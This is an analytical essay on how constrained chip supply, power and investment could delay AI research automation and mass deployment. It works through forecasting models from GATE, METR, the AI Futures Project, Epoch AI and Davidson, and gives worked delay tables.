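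GATE's lower ceiling on software efficiency is 10,000 times today's level. Software would reach it in a little over eight years if efficiency tripled each year, or in four if it grew tenfold each year. For a target beyond that point, the two-year response lag again adds a delay of about nine months, because growth in the number and quality of chips has to make up the whole shortfall. Worn-out chips also become a bigger problem, because without further software gains to outweigh the wear, effective compute would shrink by about a quarter in every year without deliveries.

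## When does limited capacity cost years rather than months?

Limited chip supply must persist for most of the way to full automation to delay it by several years. In a calculation below, based on a model from METR, three years of slow compute growth delay the automation of AI research by 1.7 years, and permanently slow growth delays it by 6.6 years. The world's compute stock has been growing about threefold a year, so there is no sign of such a cap yet. A slowdown from around 2029 is more plausible, and cautious investors could cause it as easily as a shortage of factories.

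### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues tie AI time horizons directly to compute. In their model, a system's horizon depends on its effective training compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need chips. It follows that

growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + k × growth of experimental compute).

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%, and k is the return to research. If both are constant and the two kinds of compute grow together, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of horizons. If the model also includes human researchers, the growth of horizons falls by about 45% instead.

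Whitfill and colleagues checked whether ε is roughly constant by comparing systems of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where compute varies but the algorithms don't. A single slope fitted both families well, though the line flattened slightly at the top. Two families are not much evidence, and the flattening matters because the delay to a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven when the returns to compute decline as the data suggest.

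The modeled four-year delay in reaching a one-month horizon at 50% reliability assumes that compute growth stays at OpenAI's projected 2029–2030 rate after 2030. This milestone falls far short of full automation, because it covers only software tasks and allows the system to fail half of them. In this framework, full automation would be delayed even longer.

But the framework also rules out AI research speeding up without more chips. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a more optimistic forecast, in which limits on compute slow the growth of horizons "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms partly makes up for it.

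The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, found a smaller effect for a nearer milestone. In its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the median-settings date for a "superhuman coder" is December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the model used for *AI 2027*. About one of those five years came from assuming slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff. About another year came from counting the compute that experiments use, which the old model left out.

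A superhuman coder is an AI as productive as an AI company whose programmers all match its best one, work 30 times faster and have 30 copies each. This milestone covers only coding. The group doesn't separate the effects of compute and staff, so slower compute growth alone accounts for less than a year of delay.

In this model, slower compute growth also lengthens the period between automated coding and superintelligence. One commenter noticed that a setting that delayed automated coding also extended this period from 2.7 years to more than four. Another suspected that this was because compute grows more slowly by then, and tested the idea by delaying automated coding in two different ways. One setting put automated coding in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044, while the other put them in December 2039 and February 2044. The nearly identical gaps fit the explanation, although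 the commenter later added that the shape of the automation curve might also contribute.

### METR's model with other compute paths

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures model from 33 parameters to eight. Its author, Thomas Kwa, describes the parameter values as educated guesses. The central equation is

dS/dt = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β),

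where S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. As f rises, people concentrate on the tasks that remain, so each of those gets more labour. The exponents α and ζ measure the returns to labour and compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The share f follows an S-shaped curve that depends on effective compute, C × S.

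In this model, compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029. That factor falls to 2 in 2030 and then gradually to 1.25 by 2058, which roughly follows the AI Futures Project's assumptions. The median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. This falls short of full automation because it leaves out the rest of the economy and because Kwa deliberately assumes that AI never takes over the last fraction of research.

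Kwa varied the model's parameters and found that the date depends mostly on β and on how fast automation rises as AI systems improve. He did not report results for other compute paths, but the equation can be solved by hand. The table uses the middle of each parameter range, so at the start of 2026 AI can do 37.5% of research tasks and software improves fivefold a year. Reaching 99% then takes 6.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute.

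| Growth of compute per year | 99% of AI research automated | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6× throughout | Early 2032 | – |
| 2.6× until 2029, then METR's slowdown | Early 2033 | 11 months |
| 1.5× in 2026–2028, then 2.6× | Late 2033 | 1.7 years |
| 2.6× until 2029, then 1.5× | End of 2034 | 2.8 years |
| 1.5× throughout | Late 2038 | 6.6 years |

These are illustrations, not METR's results, although the second row is within a few months of METR's median. They assume that companies keep hiring at the same pace even when chips are scarce, which probably makes the delays too short.

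The slowdown already built into METR's forecast delays the modeled date of full automation by nearly a year. A three-year shortage delays it about twice as long, because it also slows software research, and the lost experiments take time to make up. Only the permanent cap pushes the date beyond 2036. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers by that year unless progress stalls, by which he means roughly that compute and staff grow more slowly from about 2030, nobody makes an architectural breakthrough, and companies find no new way to turn resources into better systems.

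### How fast is the compute stock growing?

Global AI compute capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the total had passed 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026.

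Compute has grown faster than forecasters expected. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that global compute would grow 2.25 times a year through 2027 and that the leading company's share would rise by half each year, which together would multiply that company's compute by 3.4 annually. The global stock then tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025.

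Newly installed chips provided 2.7 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. If deliveries keep growing at that rate, the total stock of compute will eventually grow by a factor of 2.7 a year too. If deliveries instead stay flat in 2026, the stock will still grow by a factor of about 1.5 that year, assuming that 30% of it wears out each year, as in GATE. A second flat year would reduce growth to a factor of about 1.2.

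A cap of 1.5 times a year starting in 2026 would therefore require deliveries to stop growing almost at once, and they haven't. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and more powerful designs accounted for the rest of the increase. One supplier's good quarter doesn't establish a trend, but it is hard to reconcile with a tight cap already in force.

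### Which physical limits could last?

Growth this fast can't continue indefinitely, and suppliers were already reporting several shortages in 2026. Forecasters need to know how long each one will take to fix.

The packaging shortage at TSMC could last about two years even if nothing goes wrong, because the company's new packaging method is not due to enter production until around 2028. A memory shortage could last two to three years if relieving it requires a plant on a new site.

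Leading-edge wafers could be scarce for longer. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for equipment. ASML's plans would raise its capacity for standard EUV machines by about 30% a year until 2028. If wafer output grew at that pace and chip designs improved by the 28% a year that Davidson measured for graphics chips, compute deliveries would grow by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

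That figure is a rough guide to what happens once AI chips can no longer displace others on existing production lines. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that the web spread quickly because offices and homes already had computers, many connected to modems or networks. AI has had a similar head start from existing fabs, and that head start will eventually run out. ASML's figure measures new machines, not the installed stock, and newer machines may process more wafers each, so 1.7 should not be read as a hard ceiling.

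Electricity is different because demand for it rises with the entire compute stock, not just with the chips delivered that year. The 15 million H100 equivalents needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice New York City's consumption. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in each of the two years in which its computing power quadrupled, so its compute per watt rose by about a third a year. If the world's stock kept tripling with similar gains in efficiency, its power demand would grow 2.25 times a year. After three years, it would rise from 10 gigawatts to about 114.

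The largest power plants in the United States have historically taken two to six years to build, though Epoch AI expects AI developers to take two to three. Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years and is expected to be finished in late 2029 or 2030. Developers can build many sites at once, so these durations alone don't determine how fast supply can grow. But a power shortage could last longer than a packaging shortage, because demand would grow by a larger amount each year.

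On these figures, a cap of 2 to 3 times a year seems plausible for the rest of the decade. The 1.5-times cap seems more plausible in the 2030s, after AI has taken over the capacity now used to make other chips. It could come sooner if investors lose confidence.

### Limits on spending

A company's stock of compute can grow slowly even when chip factories have room to expand. If the company raises its chip budget by 20% a year and each dollar buys 28% more compute annually, the compute it buys grows only about 1.5-fold a year. Building more fabs would not speed this up; the company would have to find more money or pay less for its chips.

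OpenAI's spending on compute rose from about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 to about $13 billion in mid-2025. If it kept growing 2.2 times a year, it would reach about $670 billion in mid-2030. Somebody has to supply the money before knowing how much the resulting AI will earn. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

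Epoch AI expects investors to wait for the returns on each expansion before committing more money. Longer construction times extend that wait, so the physical and financial delays reinforce each other. Investor caution is still different from a supply shortage. Full order books at ASML and TSMC suggest that supply is the tighter limit in 2026, but the projection used by Whitfill and colleagues slows because OpenAI planned to increase its spending more slowly.

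Higher revenue or expectations can lift a spending limit within months if suppliers have spare capacity. They may not, because chipmakers who doubted their customers' forecasts will have built less. The resulting physical shortage takes years to relieve, even when buyers have more money to spend. A loss of confidence can also slow growth just when the factories ordered during the boom begin production.

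In its forecast update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project said it had not revised its compute inputs since December 2025. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, wrote that he now expected more capital spending than he had then. The model's compute growth may therefore be too slow for the next few years, although this doesn't tell us much about the 2030s.

### Will high prices end the shortage?

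The case for a long shortage is that each stage of expansion is slower than the last. Epoch AI thinks companies can't shorten lead times enough to prevent a slowdown. By the time a new fab reaches full output, companies may want several times as much compute. Shortages can also move along the supply chain, so a customer who gets enough wafers may still have to wait for packaging, and then for electricity.

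The opposing case is that scarcity makes expansion profitable. TSMC and ASML are both expanding, and developers can apply for permits before they have secured all their funding. Epoch AI acknowledges that a government could shorten lead times by spending enough upfront, and that robots or AI-designed projects might eventually shorten them too. *AI 2030*, Epoch AI's report on the consequences of further scaling, argues that current trends in compute, investment, hardware and energy can feasibly continue until 2030. It considers a change in society's approach, such as a shift in investor sentiment, among the most credible reasons the trend might break.

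The two Epoch AI publications conflict less than they first appear to. The essay on lead times concerns a company's total stock of compute, and allows that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of it. *AI 2030* is mainly about whether continued growth is feasible. Feasible growth may still not happen if investors want to see some profit first.

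So far, the evidence favours rapid expansion. Compute growth in 2025 beat the *AI 2027* forecast, and deliveries were still rising quickly in 2026. But most of this growth came from existing factories, so it is weak evidence of how well the industry can keep up with demand once it has to build new ones.

The largest unknown is how much AI itself could increase chip supply. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out automated hardware research and any unprecedented acceleration of chip production. Halstead thinks that including them would make it quite unlikely that AI would take five years or more to get from automated coding to matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If he is right, a cap on supply might ease just as AI became capable enough to help remove it. But machines and power plants would still take time to build, and Halstead's view is a judgement rather than the result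 of a supply-chain simulation.

The delay depends on which position is right. Suppose chip supply would have tripled each year but grows only 1.5 times a year for three years, until new capacity catches up. If software also triples every year and software research needs no chips, full automation slips by about 11 months. If that research depends on chips, as in METR's equation, the delay is closer to the 1.7 years in the table above. A permanent cap can cause a delay several times as long.

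### When the delay reaches years

Whether a cap delays full automation by months or years depends on how far away the training requirement is, how fast software progresses and how long the cap lasts. The next table applies the growth-cap formula to a compute stock that would otherwise triple every year, with a cap that begins immediately and lasts until AI reaches the target.

| Software gain per year | 2× cap, target 3 OOMs away | 2× cap, target 8 OOMs away | 1.5× cap, target 3 OOMs away | 1.5× cap, target 8 OOMs away |
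|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 1.4 years | 3.7 years | 3.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 3× | 9 months | 1.9 years | 1.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 10× | 3 months | 9 months | 6 months | 1.4 years |

With the looser cap, the delay exceeds two years only when software improves slowly and the target is distant. With the tighter cap, slow software improvement or a distant target is enough, unless software improves tenfold a year. These delays were calculated as if chip supply did not affect software progress, so they are probably too low, especially in the bottom row.

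How long a growth cap lasts matters as much as how tight it is. With software tripling each year, a 1.5-times cap would have to last more than six years to delay full automation by two years, and a 2-times cap would have to last nearly 11. A packaging shortage that ends in 2028 can't cause that much delay by itself, but a series of shortages that runs into the late 2030s could.

A cap causes less delay if it starts closer to the date AI would otherwise arrive. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives 2034 as GATE's date for human-level AI with median settings, and the late 2020s or early 2030s for the Full Takeoff Model after an update to its compute and software data. Suppose human-level AI would arrive at the start of 2034 if hardware and software both kept tripling. A 1.5-times cap from the start of 2029 would delay it by about 2.3 years. If AI would otherwise arrive at the start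 of 2031, the same cap would delay it by 11 months. With a 2-times cap, the delays would be about 14 months and five months. GATE already includes some cost of rapid expansion, so adding the full delay to its date would count part of the slowdown twice.

Recent forecasts have moved towards the shorter case, at least for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. If the milestone is reached in 2028, a compute slowdown that begins in 2029 can still delay later ones, including full automation.

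A slowdown adds more to the wait when full automation is further away. The AI Futures Project made this point when a reader asked how another year of data would change its uncertainty. Compute and staff grow more slowly in the later years of its model, so evidence for a longer timeline also spreads the possible dates over more years. A cap on compute growth therefore does little to the earliest dates in a forecast but can push the latest ones back by a decade or more. For example, if the target is eight orders of magnitude away and software improves by a factor of 1.7 a year, permanently capping compute growth at a factor of 1.5 a year moves the date from about 11 years away to nearly 20.

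## How long does chip supply hold back mass deployment?

When AI first becomes able to do every task, there may be too few chips to run it in place of the human workforce. In the calculations below, the resulting delay before mass deployment ranges from zero to about six years. The delay is longest if training the first fully capable system takes little compute, because developers can then build it while the compute stock is still small. GATE and the Full Takeoff Model both assume that training takes a very large amount of compute, so in both models mass deployment follows capability fairly quickly.

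### Capable AI, and enough of it

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's test for whether AI "could fully automate" a task is whether it could produce more of the task's output than people did. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion equally good ones. Automating one task can raise the threshold for others. Once AI takes over email, the people who used to write it may move into programming, and AI must then be able to outproduce a larger programming workforce.

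His other measure is the first year in which the world can run 10 billion AIs able to do all cognitive tasks. It is meant to mark the point where AI's combined cognitive ability clearly exceeds humanity's. Ten billion is only slightly more than the human population, but AI workers don't sleep, retire or go to school, and they can leave easy tasks to smaller models. *Monte Carlo analysis*, the results page of the interactive version, lists the year of the first AI able to do all cognitive tasks and the year of 100% automation in separate columns.

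In the earlier example in which every chip arrives two years late, a developer could keep the largest training run on schedule by giving it 9% of the compute stock instead of 1%. No developer can keep deployment on schedule this way, because replacing the workforce already takes most of the stock, so deployment slips by a full year. A growth cap also delays deployment more than capability, because the cap is in effect for longer before deployment.

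### GATE's digital workers

*GATE* starts in 2025 with 10^28 effective FLOP a year for running AI. How many digital workers that supports depends on the task. Epoch AI based its figure for the easiest tasks on early programs for recognising printed characters, which use a little under 10^15 FLOP a year at about a million FLOP per character and 20 characters a second. For the hardest tasks, it started from the estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the human brain, then multiplied it by 10 to 100 because the brain is unusually efficient. The result is 10^24 FLOP a year for each worker, which takes about 33 H100s, or $1 million worth of chips.

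On the hardest tasks, the starting stock would therefore run 10^28 / 10^24 = 10,000 digital workers. The world's labour force is about 3.6 billion people, so matching that number would take 360,000 times as much effective compute, or about 5.6 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute cost of the hardest tasks could be off by two orders of magnitude either way, so the shortfall could be from 3.6 to 7.6 orders of magnitude.

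The shortfall of 5.6 orders of magnitude is an upper bound, because most work needs far less compute. In GATE, the compute needed to run a task rises steadily with difficulty, by nine orders of magnitude from the easiest task to the hardest. A worker on a task of middle difficulty needs only about 3 × 10^19 FLOP a year, so the starting stock could run more than 300 million of them. If 3.6 billion digital workers were spread evenly over all tasks, each would need 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP a year on average, or about 1.6 H100s, and the shortfall would be 4.2 orders of magnitude. The hardest tenth of tasks would use nearly 90% of that compute, while the easier half would need only a little over half of the starting stock.

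The upper bound becomes more realistic near the end of automation. By default, workers in GATE can move freely from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If the whole workforce ended up in the hardest jobs, AI would have to match 3.6 billion people in those jobs, at 10^24 FLOP per person.

### Why expensive training shortens the wait

By the time anyone can train a fully capable system, the compute stock will be much larger than it was in 2025. Let T be the training requirement and a the share of a year's compute that goes into the largest run. On the capability date, the stock can then perform T / a effective FLOP a year. If replacing the workforce takes W digital workers who need R effective FLOP a year each, deployment comes

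ln(a × W × R / T) / (h + s) years

after capability. If a × W × R is smaller than T, there is no wait at all. A higher training requirement shortens the wait, because developers need more chips to reach capability in the first place. Putting a larger share of the chips into the run lengthens it, but only by bringing the capability date forward.

The table shows how long chip supply delays mass deployment if the largest training run uses 10% of a year's compute and software efficiency triples every year. "Workforce" means 3.6 billion digital workers spread over all tasks, with GATE's compute requirements for each task. "10 billion" means Davidson's 10 billion AIs, all doing GATE's hardest tasks.

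| Training requirement (effective FLOP) | Workforce, chips grow 3× a year | Workforce, chips grow 1.5× a year | 10 billion, chips grow 3× a year | 10 billion, chips grow 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 | 2.3 years | 3.4 years | 4.2 years | 6.1 years |
| 10^30 | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 10^31 | 3 months | 4 months | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 10^32 | None | None | 1 year | 1.5 years |
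| 10^33 or more | None | None | None | None |

Slower chip growth lengthens each wait by 46%, on top of any delay to the capability date. The figures are optimistic in one respect, because they are based on digital workers using the entire compute stock. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute lies outside the leading laboratories, and that some of it probably runs recommender systems and robots, for example. The owners of that compute may not want to give it up.

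GATE's default training requirement and Davidson's median are both around 10^36, far below the bottom of the table. Davidson warns that when the requirement is low, there may not be enough compute to run the AIs. In his model, the world can typically run 10 billion AIs less than two years after training the first, because training on that scale already takes a huge stock of chips and by then AI is improving hardware and software extremely quickly.

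The table leaves out that, in GATE, the first system able to do every task would need 100,000 times the minimum running compute for the hardest ones, or 10^29 FLOP a year per worker. The earlier default example reaches full automation after about 11 years, with a compute stock of about 2 × 10^36 effective FLOP a year. That stock could replace only 20 million workers on the hardest tasks, and replacing the whole workforce across all tasks would take about 3.5 times as much. But the extra compute needed falls with the square of the training run's size, so at the example's growth rates the shortage would end after about three months.

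Chip supply therefore matters most for deployment if the training requirement is much lower than the estimates in GATE and the Full Takeoff Model. Capable AI would then arrive sooner than in either model, and more of the wait for mass automation would come after it arrives.

### What AI workers cost to run now

The 15 million H100 equivalents in operation by January 2026 could perform about 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP a year, 45 times as much as GATE's starting stock. Starting from the larger stock, the shortfall for the hardest tasks is 3.9 orders of magnitude instead of 5.6.

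Present systems also seem to need less compute per worker than GATE's hardest tasks do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compares the number of tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI's systems process in a day with the number a person processes while reading, thinking and writing. The article estimates 7 million digital workers, though Epoch AI's one-line summary gives tens of millions. Even if OpenAI had used every AI chip in the world to run 7 million workers, each would have needed only about two H100s. OpenAI has only a small part of the world's chips and doesn't use all of them to serve customers, so the true number of chips per worker must be much lower.

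Going from 7 million workers to 3.6 billion is an increase of 2.7 orders of magnitude. But the estimate covers only the narrow set of tasks that AI could do in October 2025. Harder tasks may take many more tokens, as GATE assumes, and a system that makes mistakes needs extra compute to check its work.

Other forecasts also imply a short wait. AI 2027 predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human speed on 6% of its compute. If one AI running at 50 times human speed counts as 50 workers, that is equivalent to 50 million workers, and all of the company's compute could support more than 800 million. In October 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the planned expansion of AI compute could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. However, an agent that handles one kind of task does not fully replace a worker.

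Epoch AI also reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Falling prices are more relevant to deployment than to the capability date, because developers can distil a fully capable system only once it exists. If running efficiency improved 13-fold a year, the 2.3-year wait in the table would shrink to 1.4 years, and slower chip growth would add four months to the wait instead of 13. That rate of improvement is probably too optimistic, since prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits.

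Chips may not be the tightest limit at that stage. In the growth model Davidson uses, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stay the same. Firms could run out of profitable work for digital workers before they run out of chips. Regulation and the effort of reorganising workplaces can also slow adoption, and Davidson leaves these delays out of his forecasts of AI's economic impact.

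### Could AI relieve the shortage?

AI could help produce the chips it runs on. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) describes three feedback loops with very different delays.

In the software loop, AI develops better methods for training and running AI. The main delay is training a new leading system, which takes about three months. Improving an existing system takes much less time.

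In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and existing fabs make better chips. A fab can start making a new design within weeks, but new manufacturing technology takes months to introduce. Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many new chips as already exist would then take about a year, because Nvidia's AI chip revenue had been doubling roughly every 12 months. If the stock tripled each year, as it did in 2025, at least two-thirds of it would always be less than a year old, and a better design would spread quickly.

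In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and operate more fabs. Each round takes years, and this loop probably starts last. Chip research is harder to automate than software work, which is entirely virtual, because chip researchers pass on much of their knowledge in person and have to test ideas in physical experiments. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and progress in robotics has been slow.

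Despite the long delay, Davidson and colleagues think chip production is the loop most likely to keep accelerating by itself. Doubling the number of robots can double the rate at which they build more, whereas new ideas get harder to find. They put the chance at about 80% for chip production, 65% for chip technology and 50% for software, but call these numbers very rough.

In one of their scenarios, software quickly improves about 1,000-fold and then slows, and faster progress has to wait for more chips. A 1,000-fold gain in running efficiency would more than cover the roughly 170-fold shortfall behind the 2.3-year wait, without any new chips. Chip supply would then limit the next, more capable systems more than the replacement of today's workforce.

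Davidson and Hadshar (2025) look more closely at physical production in *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and giving each worker advice. They estimate that this could double each worker's output, that better-run firms could triple output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together these gains would increase output roughly tenfold, and a forum version of the paper, *The industrial explosion*, suggests that they could arrive within a few years.

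After that, robots would build more robots. The world's robot population most recently took six years to double, but Davidson and Hadshar think a fully automated system could initially double it in about a year. One of their two estimates starts from American manufacturing, which produces about half the value of its physical capital each year. At that rate, the capital could reproduce itself in two years, and good AI management might halve that time.

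Their other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Doubling the number of robots that fast, however, would require building new factories in weeks, when they normally take one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect building that fast to raise costs greatly, so they lengthen this estimate to about a year as well.

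They describe the work as a rough research note, and its averages may not apply to fabs. Davidson and Hadshar point out that one kind of equipment could hold back everything else if it improves slowly and has no substitute. EUV machines are an obvious candidate.

A tenfold increase in output would let the same number of people work on ten fabs at once, but it wouldn't make each fab ten times faster to build. It would therefore raise the cap on chip growth more than it would shorten the delay for any one fab. The cap is the bigger obstacle when the target is distant.

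### Which steps could AI speed up?

GATE leaves out both effects because its adjustment-cost parameters are constant. In his review for Epoch AI, Greenblatt called the model's assumptions about such questions "fatal" because, as far as he could tell, they effectively ignored superhuman performance.

The case against a large speed-up is that much of the time it takes to build a fab isn't spent thinking. Officials have to approve permits, crews have to pour concrete, suppliers have to make the machines, and wafers have to go through the production line before engineers can learn from them. AI could save more time on some of these steps than on others.

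Chip design is the easiest step to shorten, because it is mostly computer work and a finished design can often go straight to an existing production line. But faster design does not increase the number of wafers.

**Permits and construction** take 38 months in the United States but only 19 in Taiwan, according to Exyte, so the longer time isn't physically necessary. AI could prepare applications and coordinate building crews around the clock, but governments would have to speed up their own decisions. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Davidson and Hadshar note that very ambitious factories have gone up in under a year. People, rather than AI, achieved all these shorter times, though a fab is harder to build than a data centre or those factories.

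The supply of chipmaking machines is harder to expand. Even if AI helped ASML assemble each EUV machine faster, existing orders would keep new customers waiting. Supplying them would take more machines, so ASML's suppliers would have to expand too. Davidson and colleagues likewise distinguish the final assembly of a fab from the much longer process of making the machines that make its machines.

**Yield** could improve faster if better analysis reduced the number of trials needed, but analysis can't shorten the time wafers spend on the line in each trial. Suppose that time is three months, and engineers need six trials in a row to bring a fab to full output. The ramp-up then takes 18 months. If AI gets the same result from three trials, it saves nine months.

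If AI helped an American fab match Taiwan's construction time and halved that 18-month ramp-up, the total would fall from 56 months to 28, but this might still come too late for the first wave of deployment. In the table's case where the training requirement is 10^29 FLOP and chips grow 1.5-fold a year, replacing the workforce takes 3.4 years after the capability date. If developers start new fabs on that date and the fabs take 56 months, they open too late to make a difference. If the fabs take 28 months and the compute stock then triples each year, deployment comes about four months sooner. To save more time, AI would have to start speeding up construction years before it could do every task.
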